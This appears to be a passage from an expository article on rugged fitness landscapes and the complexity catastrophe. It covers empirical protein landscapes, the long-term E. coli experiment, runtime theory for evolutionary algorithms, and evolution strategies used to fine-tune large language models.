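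Small populations did even better on the three 2026 landscapes. With 100 individuals, between 18% and 21% of populations reached a high peak, because some of them crossed valleys by chance, as Wright had expected. On the TetR landscape, populations of 100 did no better than populations of 100 million.

All four landscapes are very rugged. Shuffling the measured values among the genotypes, which makes a landscape uncorrelated, hardly changed the number of peaks in three of them. The real CRP, Fis and IHF landscapes had 93%, 96% and 103% as many peaks as their shuffled versions, and the TetR landscape had 77% as many.

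Measurement error probably explains part of this, because random errors also make neighbouring genotypes look unrelated. When the researchers remeasured 130 sites for each of the three proteins, the new values correlated with the old ones at only 0.73 to 0.81. When Westmann and colleagues treated differences within the noise as ties for TetR, the share of walks that reached a high peak rose to between 25% and 37%, depending on how much noise they assumed.

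The experiments also measured how strongly a site switches off a gene, which is not the same as fitness. Westmann and colleagues note that the strongest control isn't always best for the bacterium.

Other landscapes of this kind are much smoother. Reciprocal sign epistasis affects 30% of mutation pairs in the TetR landscape, 12.5% in the DHFR landscape, and about 4.5% in comparable DNA sites from eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi.

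### Are higher peaks easier to reach?

Papkou and colleagues suggested that populations find DHFR's high peaks because higher peaks have larger basins, and wrote that models such as the NK model don't predict such easy access. Li and Zhang (2025) tested how general this easy access is in *On the Probability of Reaching High Peaks in Fitness Landscapes*. They reproduced the DHFR result almost exactly, at 76.4%, and then counted the walks that ended in the top 14% of peaks in the full DHFR landscape and in each of five others.

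| Landscape | Sites varied | Genotypes | Peaks | Peaks compared with shuffled landscape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DHFR, all genotypes | 9, four states each | 261,382 | 4,055 | 43% |
| Site that starts protein production, *E. coli* | 9, four states | 197,890 | 2,388 | 27% |
| Transfer RNA, yeast | 10, two or three states | 4,176 | 85 | 27% |
| Coronavirus spike protein | 15, two states | 32,739 | 135 | 7% |
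| Fluorescent protein, sea anemone | 13, two states | 8,192 | 75 | 13% |
| GB1 | 4, twenty states | 149,362 | 182 | 9% |

The share of walks that reached the top 14% of peaks varied across landscapes from 32.4% to 96.9%. Higher peaks tended to have larger basins in every landscape, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.97. But the fluorescent protein landscape had the strongest correlation and the lowest share of walks reaching the top peaks. So a large basin doesn't make a peak a likely endpoint on real landscapes either.

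Li and Zhang then compared each real landscape with simulated rough Mount Fuji landscapes of the same size and a similar share of peaks. Walks generally reached high peaks about as often on the real landscapes as on the simulated ones, or less often. The DHFR result is therefore expected from random fitness values plus an overall slope.

They also corrected Papkou and colleagues' estimate that an uncorrelated landscape would have about as many peaks as DHFR's 514. Papkou and colleagues had multiplied the number of working genotypes by 1/28, the chance that a random genotype is fitter than its 27 neighbours. This undercounts peaks, because some of a working genotype's neighbours don't work, which makes it more likely than a random genotype to be a peak. Shuffling fitness among the working genotypes gives about 1,487 peaks, nearly three times as many as DHFR has.

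Li and Zhang conclude that ruggedness largely determines whether populations reach high peaks. In their simulated landscapes, it had about 63 times as much influence as the correlation between peak height and basin size. The real landscapes they analyzed fit this conclusion less well. The fluorescent protein landscape has 13% as many peaks as its shuffled version, yet only 32.4% of walks succeed. The full DHFR landscape has 43% as many peaks as its shuffled version, and 69.1% of walks succeed. The two landscapes also differ in size and in the number of states per site, so comparing them can't show which feature matters most.

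### How many sites interact at once?

In the NK model, the height of reachable peaks depends on K, and high-order epistasis gives some idea of a protein's K. High-order epistasis is any combined effect of three or more mutations that can't be predicted from their single and pairwise effects.

If each interaction in a system of N sites involves at most m sites, a mutation changes at most a share m/N of the interactions, even if every possible group of m sites interacts. The share is the same in the NK model with K = m − 1. A protein with only pairwise interactions would therefore resemble an NK landscape with K = 1 in this respect, however many partners each site has. In *The Evolution of Fitness Landscapes*, Parks, Chen and colleagues (2026) also advise against reading K as the literal number of a gene's interaction partners.

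Yeonwoo Park, Brian Metzger and Joseph Thornton argued in *The simplicity of protein sequence-function relationships* (2024) that high-order epistasis is minor. They reanalysed 20 protein datasets, measuring each mutation's effect against the average of all genotypes instead of one reference protein. With a correction for the limited range of the measurements, single and pairwise effects explained at least 92% of the variation in every dataset and a median of 96%.

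Thomas Dupic, Angela Phillips and Michael Desai replied in the same year. They showed that the new method is mathematically equivalent to the one behind many of the original analyses, so it gives the same landscapes. They argued that Park and colleagues had only interpreted the numbers differently, and that the results don't show that epistasis is unimportant. Palash Sethi and Juannan Zhou then applied neural networks to ten datasets and found that high-order interactions accounted for very little of the variation due to epistasis in some proteins and up to 60% in others.

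Studies of DHFR have found both ruggedness and correlation in its landscapes. Tamer, Gaszek and colleagues (2019), in *High-Order Epistasis in Catalytic Power of Dihydrofolate Reductase*, found that high-order epistasis between resistance mutations makes the landscape rugged. In Papkou and colleagues' data, effects involving up to three letters at a time explain 93% of the variation in fitness. They would explain only 1% on an uncorrelated landscape of the same size. The landscape is therefore far from uncorrelated, but it still has hundreds of peaks.

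A small unexplained remainder could matter much more in a longer protein. Suppose a share v of the variation in fitness is random and depends on the whole genotype, while N sites with two alleles each contribute equally to the rest. The random part then changes fitness more than the mutated site does once

v / (1 − v) > 2/N

If v is 4%, the share of variation left unexplained in Park and colleagues' median dataset, this happens above 48 sites. This is the worst case, because part of that 4% may be measurement error or come from interactions among small groups of sites. But explaining 96% of the variation across a few sites doesn't rule out a rugged landscape for the whole protein.

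### Bacteria that keep improving

The long-term *E. coli* experiment tests whether populations stall when the whole genome can mutate. Richard Lenski started 12 populations in 1988, and researchers have moved them to fresh sugar solution every day since, apart from a few pauses. They freeze samples so they can later grow evolved bacteria in competition with their ancestors. They define fitness as the number of times the evolved bacteria double divided by the number of times the ancestor doubles in the same flask.

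If the populations had reached peaks and stopped, their fitness would have levelled off. In 2013 Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski compared a curve that levels off with a power law, which slows down but never stops rising. The power law fit better. With t as the number of generations, it is roughly

fitness = (1 + 0.005t)^0.095

The power law gives a relative fitness of 1.45 after 10,000 generations, 1.69 after 50,000 and 1.77 after 80,000. National Geographic reported that a power law fitted to the first 20,000 generations accurately predicted the next 30,000. The Scientist's *Constant Evolution* describes a later comparison of nine populations between generations 40,000 and 60,000. All nine had improved, and by more than the power law predicted.

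The experiment is still running. Barrick (2025) reports in *Return of the coli* that the team froze samples from generation 82,500 in November 2025. When the populations reached generation 80,000 in 2024, the team was "pretty sure" that fitness was at a record high but gave no measurement in its announcement.

These populations have already climbed for longer than one would expect on an uncorrelated landscape. The *E. coli* genome has about 4.6 million letters, so each genotype has about 14 million neighbours. A random adaptive walk with that many neighbours takes about 17 steps from an average starting point, and Lenski's bacteria were much fitter than an average genotype when they started. He estimated that 10 to 20 beneficial mutations had spread through each population in the first 20,000 generations, and the populations kept improving long after that. (The figure of 100 that Kaznatcheev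 cites also covers mutations that spread without being beneficial.)

However, improvements have become harder to find. Couce and colleagues (2024), in *Changing fitness effects of mutations through long-term bacterial evolution*, inserted pieces of DNA throughout the genomes of ancestral and evolved bacteria. Far fewer of these insertions were beneficial in the evolved bacteria. Insertions mostly disable genes, so other kinds of mutation may still offer more room to improve.

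Under the power law, fitness rises by about 7% each time the elapsed time doubles, so its growth slows. The bacteria could produce this slowdown by climbing one smooth hill or by crossing valleys from peak to peak, so the slowdown alone doesn't show which they are doing.

*Module-Selection Balance in the Evolution of Modular Organisms* (2026) predicts that if mutations affect separate functions, all the functions will eventually improve at the same rate, whereas if most mutations affect several functions, later progress will come mainly from one function. Genetic changes in the bacteria over 60,000 generations were consistent with the first prediction, which is some indirect evidence that their mutations affect separate functions. Measuring the functions directly would be a better test.

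The shape of the curve also depends on how researchers define fitness. *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments* (Fink and Manhart, 2026) shows that measuring fitness per generation rather than per growth cycle can change the size of a mutation's effect, whether epistasis appears, and even which mutant ranks higher. The exact power law may therefore be specific to the per-generation measure, but nine populations beat their own ancestors, which is good evidence that they kept improving.

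### Do inventions show a complexity catastrophe?

Lee Fleming and Olav Sorenson tested the idea outside biology in *Technology as a complex adaptive system* (2001). They treated an invention as a combination of existing technologies and analysed about 17,000 US patents from 1990. Their N was the number of technology categories the patent office had assigned to a patent. Their K was the interdependence of those technologies, which they estimated from how easily earlier inventors had combined each one with others. They measured an invention's usefulness by how often later patents cited it.

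Patents that combined moderately interdependent technologies received the most citations, and those that combined highly interdependent ones received fewer. Fleming and Sorenson took this as support for the complexity catastrophe. The pattern resembles Kauffman and Weinberger's simulations, in which the height of reachable peaks first rose with K and then fell.

However, inventors may rarely combine a technology with others because it is specialised or unfamiliar, and either could reduce citations even if the components are not interdependent. Inventors can also use theory to predict which combinations will work, whereas an adaptive walk has to try each mutation. Fleming and Sorenson themselves concluded that invention differs from biological evolution in important ways.

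### Too few sites to show a decline

The catastrophe is a claim about what happens as N grows, but the measured landscapes have only 4 to 15 sites. Extending the DHFR experiment from 9 letters to 18 would require measuring 69 billion genotypes, and the whole gene has about 10^287 possible versions. Chen and Tang cite DHFR's 74 high peaks among 514 to show that most local peaks can be far from the best, but their theorems concern very large N, so data on nine letters can't test them.

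The measured sites may not be typical either. Papkou and colleagues chose three neighbouring amino acids in the active site of the enzyme DHFR. Such sites may interact more than most, in which case the landscape for the rest of the gene would be smoother. They acknowledge that the choice of sites can affect a landscape's properties.

Some researchers use models to estimate the landscape of a whole protein. *Inferring protein fitness landscapes from laboratory evolution experiments* did this for all 186 amino acids of a DHFR enzyme. Greedy walks on the estimated landscape from 1,600 random sequences all ended at the same peak, 79 changes away from the natural enzyme. This would be strong evidence against the catastrophe if the model were accurate that far from the sequences used to build it, but nobody has measured the fitness of the random sequences.

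Success rates based on the ranking of peaks would not reveal the catastrophe even with more sites. Li and Zhang simulated uncorrelated landscapes with five to ten sites, and at every size about 25% of walks reached the top 14% of peaks. Such a rate can stay the same while all the peaks, even the best-ranked ones, get closer to the landscape's average fitness.

A more informative experiment would vary increasing numbers of sites in the same protein and measure how much of the possible fitness gain walks achieve. But the expected decline is small over the range researchers can measure now. In the uncorrelated NK model, going from five loci to ten lowers the average peak height only from about 0.66 to 0.65.

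## When do evolutionary algorithms fail on large problems?

Biologists can measure only landscapes with a few sites, but mathematicians can prove how an evolutionary algorithm's search time grows with problem size. They usually start with the simplest case, the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm, which has one parent and one child. The first parent is a random string of n bits. At each step, the algorithm copies the parent, flips each bit of the copy with probability 1/n, and keeps the child if it is at least as fit as the parent. On average one bit flips, but any number can, so the algorithm can eventually leave any peak except the highest.

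### Three problems with the same number of genotypes

In OneMax, fitness is the number of ones in a string of n bits. If i zeros remain, a child flips one of them and nothing else with probability at least i/(en), where e is about 2.72. The average wait for an improvement is therefore at most en/i children. Adding up these waits gives a total of order n log n, and *Multiplicative Drift Analysis* (2011) bounds the average total by en(1 + ln(n/2)).

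Jump has the same slope until only k zeros remain. Strings with fewer zeros form a valley, where each is less fit than every string on the slope, except the best string, which is all ones. To cross the valley, a child must flip exactly the k remaining zeros, which has a probability of about 1/(en^k). Droste, Jansen and Wegener proved in 2002 that the average time is therefore of order n^k.

In Needle, one string is fit and all the others are equally unfit, so the algorithm drifts at random. *Exponential Upper Bounds for the Runtime of Randomized Search Heuristics* (2020) gives an average of about 1.58 × 2^n children needed to find the fit string, compared with 2^n guesses for random guessing. The algorithm is slower because 37% of children are exact copies of their parents and test nothing new.

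The table shows roughly how many children each problem requires.

| Bits | OneMax | Jump, k = 2 | Jump, k = 5 | Needle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 180 | 1,000 | 7 million | 1.7 million |
| 100 | 1,300 | 27,000 | 26 billion | 2 × 10^30 |
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 2.7 million | 2.7 × 10^15 | 1.7 × 10^301 |

The differences depend on how many bits must change together before fitness rises, not on the size of the space, which is 2^n genotypes for all three problems. Each extra bit multiplies the wait by about n. The time therefore grows as a power of n if the number of bits that must change together stays fixed, and at least exponentially if that number grows in proportion to n.

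### What does the no-free-lunch theorem add?

In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready proved that all search methods that never test a genotype twice do equally well on average over every possible assignment of fitness values. Averaging over every assignment amounts to searching an uncorrelated landscape, so no choice of mutation or crossover can make search efficient on such a landscape.

It doesn't limit search on OneMax or Jump, where neighbours usually have similar fitness. Such problems are a tiny share of all possible ones, but so are all the problems that a person could write down. Even with only two possible fitness values, describing a typical problem on 100 bits requires a table with about 10^30 entries.

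### What helps an algorithm cross a valley?

According to *Runtime Analysis of a Heavy-Tailed (1+(λ,λ)) Genetic Algorithm on Jump Functions* (2020), standard algorithms that use only mutation need at least order n^k children to cross Jump's valley, whatever their population size. This includes algorithms that discard all the parents in every generation, which allows less fit children to survive. Increasing the chance of flipping many bits at once reduces the number of children needed by a factor that grows quickly with k, but for a fixed k the number is still of order n^k.

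Accepting worse strings helps little on Jump because most steps from the valley's edge lead the wrong way. Even if the algorithm accepted every change, k random single-bit flips would correct the k zeros with probability only k!/n^k. Accepting worse strings can help much more if the valley is a narrow path. Pietro Oliveto and colleagues proved in 2018 that the (1+1) algorithm's time on such a path depends on the valley's length, while the time for two methods that sometimes accept worse solutions, including one based on population genetics, depends mainly on the valley's depth.

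Crossover, which combines two parents, can narrow the valley. Suppose two parents at the edge have k zeros each and share all but one of them. If a child takes each bit from a random parent, it has a one in four chance of getting a one at both positions where the parents differ. Mutation then has to flip only the remaining k − 1 zeros. Researchers have proved that a standard algorithm with crossover and ordinary settings can cross the valley after producing on the order of n^(k−1) children.

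If the parents shared no zeros, crossover alone could produce the best string with probability 1/4^k, or one in 1,024 for k = 5, however long the string is. But members of a population usually have recent common ancestors and share most of their zeros.

### Genetic algorithms on NK problems

NK landscapes contain many valleys. If the n loci form separate blocks of b loci each, one mutation step has a probability of at least about 1/(en^b) of giving a block its best setting. The (1+1) algorithm then typically finds the global peak in at most order n^b log n children. This bound is polynomial in n for fixed b, but with 1,000 loci in blocks of ten, it exceeds 10^30 children. Crossover that keeps blocks intact can be much faster.

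Crossover gives no such advantage when K = N − 1, because the landscape is uncorrelated. *Exploring Distributed Control with the NK Model* (2020) found the complexity catastrophe as K approached N in hill-climbing simulations that lasted 5,000 generations.

*An Analysis of Phase Transition in NK Landscapes* (2011) concludes that limited epistasis (small, fixed K) makes random problems easier, even though the worst cases are NP-complete. Some algorithms try to learn which loci interact so they can change those loci together. *Analysis of Estimation of Distribution Algorithms and Genetic Algorithms on NK Landscapes* (2008) compares one of these with ordinary genetic algorithms, but describes NK landscapes as a challenge for any optimization method.

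### Can evolution tune billions of parameters?

Neural networks seem to be a counterexample to these limits. An evolution strategy tunes a network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, without calculating how each one affects the result. In each round, it makes P copies of the network, adds random noise to every parameter of each copy, and scores the copies on a task. It then averages the noise, weighted by score, and uses the result to move the original's parameters towards those of the copies that scored well and away from those that scored badly.

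In 2017, OpenAI helped revive evolution strategies when Salimans, Ho and colleagues used them to train networks to play 51 Atari games (*Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*). These networks had about three times as much practice as those trained by a standard reinforcement-learning method. They did better on 23 games and worse on 28. Larger networks did slightly better than smaller ones, although theory suggested they would take longer to train.

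Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, extended the method to language models with up to 8 billion parameters, using a population of only 30. Their main test was Countdown, where a model combines given numbers to reach a target. They compared evolution strategies with GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method that does calculate how to change each parameter.

Two groups repeated the comparison in 2026, also with populations of 30. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues found GRPO ahead of evolution strategies in seven of eight comparisons across two models and four tasks (*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*). Hoy, Wang and Pan found evolution strategies ahead on all four of their tasks after 300 rounds (*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*). The table shows accuracy on Countdown, using the better GRPO result where there were two.

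| Study | Model | Before training | Evolution strategy | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.7% | 37.3% | 14.8% |
| Qiu and colleagues | Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4% | 16.8% | 14.5% |
| Qiu and colleagues | Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2% | 66.8% | 54.2% |
| Qiu and colleagues | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1% | 61.2% | 51.3% |
| Abdi and colleagues | Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | not given | 53.0% | 56.4% |
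| Abdi and colleagues | Llama 3.2, 1 billion | not given | 15.2% | 37.6% |
| Hoy and colleagues | Qwen 3, 4 billion | 20.5% | 78.6% | 74.5% |

On the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, evolution strategies scored about the same in both studies, but GRPO did much better in the replication. So whether evolution strategies beat reinforcement learning depends heavily on how well researchers set up the reinforcement learning. The claim that a population of 30 can improve a model with billions of parameters has held up. In *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cho and Han (2026) even improved models of up to 7 billion parameters with a population of two, after they stopped normalizing the scores. Normalizing two scores turns any difference between them, however small, into +1 and −1.

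Some of this work uses large populations. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, simplified the noise so that a computer could test many more copies at once. A 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 35% on Countdown, versus 23% with GRPO in the same time on the same hardware. A 14-billion-parameter model improved from 13% to 30% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, and from 7% to 33% on the 2025 one. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, improved the method's accuracy in 11 of 14 settings, with no significant loss in the others.

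### Do only a few directions matter?

These results seem to conflict with the law that progress on Fisher's hill falls as 1/n in n dimensions. By that law, a search that keeps only improvements would need about 24 billion trials to halve its distance from the optimum in 7 billion dimensions. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (*The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, 2026) trained models of that size in 15,000 trials (500 rounds of 30 copies).

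Their analysis suggests why this was enough. If random errors in the scores are small and the slope is nearly straight over the distance that the noise covers, the average gain in one round is about

αG − α²C / (2P)

Here α is the step size, G is the steepness of the slope, P is the population size, and C is the total curvature, or how sharply performance falls away, summed over all directions. The number of parameters doesn't affect the gain along the slope, αG, and it affects the performance lost to random sideways movement, α²C/(2P), only through C.

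On Fisher's hill, every direction curves equally, so C grows in proportion to the number of dimensions. Averaging the copies then helps only by a constant factor, and halving the distance in 7 billion dimensions would still take about 10 billion trials. But if performance curves in only a few directions and is nearly flat in the rest, the problem's effective dimension is far below the parameter count, and C stays small however many parameters the model has.

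The models do move very far sideways. For 7 billion parameters and a population of 30, the noise formula gives about 15,000 units of sideways movement for each unit along the slope. Hoy and colleagues found that the parameters drifted almost exactly as a random walk would. After 100 rounds, their 4-billion-parameter model had a total movement of 87.3, and the random-walk formula predicts about 87. GRPO reached similar accuracy with a movement of 1.0.

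In a huge space, random directions are almost at right angles to the useful one, so most of each update is irrelevant to the task. *Hyper-ES* (2026) takes this as a reason to search in fewer dimensions. However, irrelevant movement prevents progress only if it does enough damage to cancel the gain from the useful part of the update.

It can still damage other abilities. Hoy and colleagues trained a model on four tasks in turn, and its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8%, while the score of a model trained with GRPO rose to 78.3%. Abdi and colleagues found that a model kept losing earlier skills after it had stopped improving on the new task. Moving in a direction that is flat for one task can therefore still affect the model's performance on others.

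Other evidence suggests that few directions matter for a given task. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, found that adjusting a few combinations of parameters can work as well as adjusting every parameter. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, cite a later result in which a model learned mathematical reasoning tasks through changes to only 13 parameters.

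Gan and Isola also tested whether pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, makes the search easier. They made thousands of random changes to a model, kept the best 50 versions and chose each answer by a vote among them. This often matched reinforcement learning on large pretrained models, but it barely helped small ones and failed on untrained ones. Some of the improvement was superficial. On one set of mathematics problems, correcting the format of answers added 19 percentage points and better reasoning added 12.

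Sarkar and colleagues' attempt to train a small language model from scratch also suggests that pretraining matters. A population of two did much worse than larger ones. With a population of about a million, the model beat a conventionally trained network of similar dimensions but a different design, though its training took about 180 times as much computing time. However, Dailey and colleagues improved an untrained image classifier with 60,000 parameters using a population of 16, so small populations can sometimes work without pretraining.

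Evolution strategies move a model to a weighted average of its mutants, which natural selection can't do with an organism, so their success doesn't show that an adaptive walk could do the same. In Dailey and colleagues' experiments, the original model kept improving for long periods in which nearly all its copies were worse than it was. The (1+1) algorithm would reject those worse copies.

### When a language model proposes the mutations

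The algorithms above all make random changes, but a language model can propose changes that are likely to help. In AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, a language model receives earlier programs with their scores and suggests edits. Automatic tests score the new programs, and the best ones become parents. The system found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best general method known since 1969.

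Such proposals could make wide valleys much easier to cross. On Jump with 1,000 bits and k = 5, random mutation makes the right change about once in 10^15 attempts. If a model trained on similar problems produced that change once in 1,000 attempts, the width of the valley would hardly matter. The no-free-lunch theorem doesn't rule this out, because the model would have an advantage only on particular kinds of problem, not on all possible ones. But a model can be worse than random mutation if it almost never produces the unusual change that a problem requires.

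*Agentic Algorithm Design* (2026) uses language models to design evolutionary algorithms and prove limits on their running times in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Its test problems include OneMax and Jump, but with a hidden string as the optimum, so a model can't just propose all ones. A well-designed algorithm can still use the scores to judge how close a guess is. If every string except the hidden one had the same score, the search would have no such guidance, and even the best algorithm would need about 2^n / 2 trials on average for strings of n bits.
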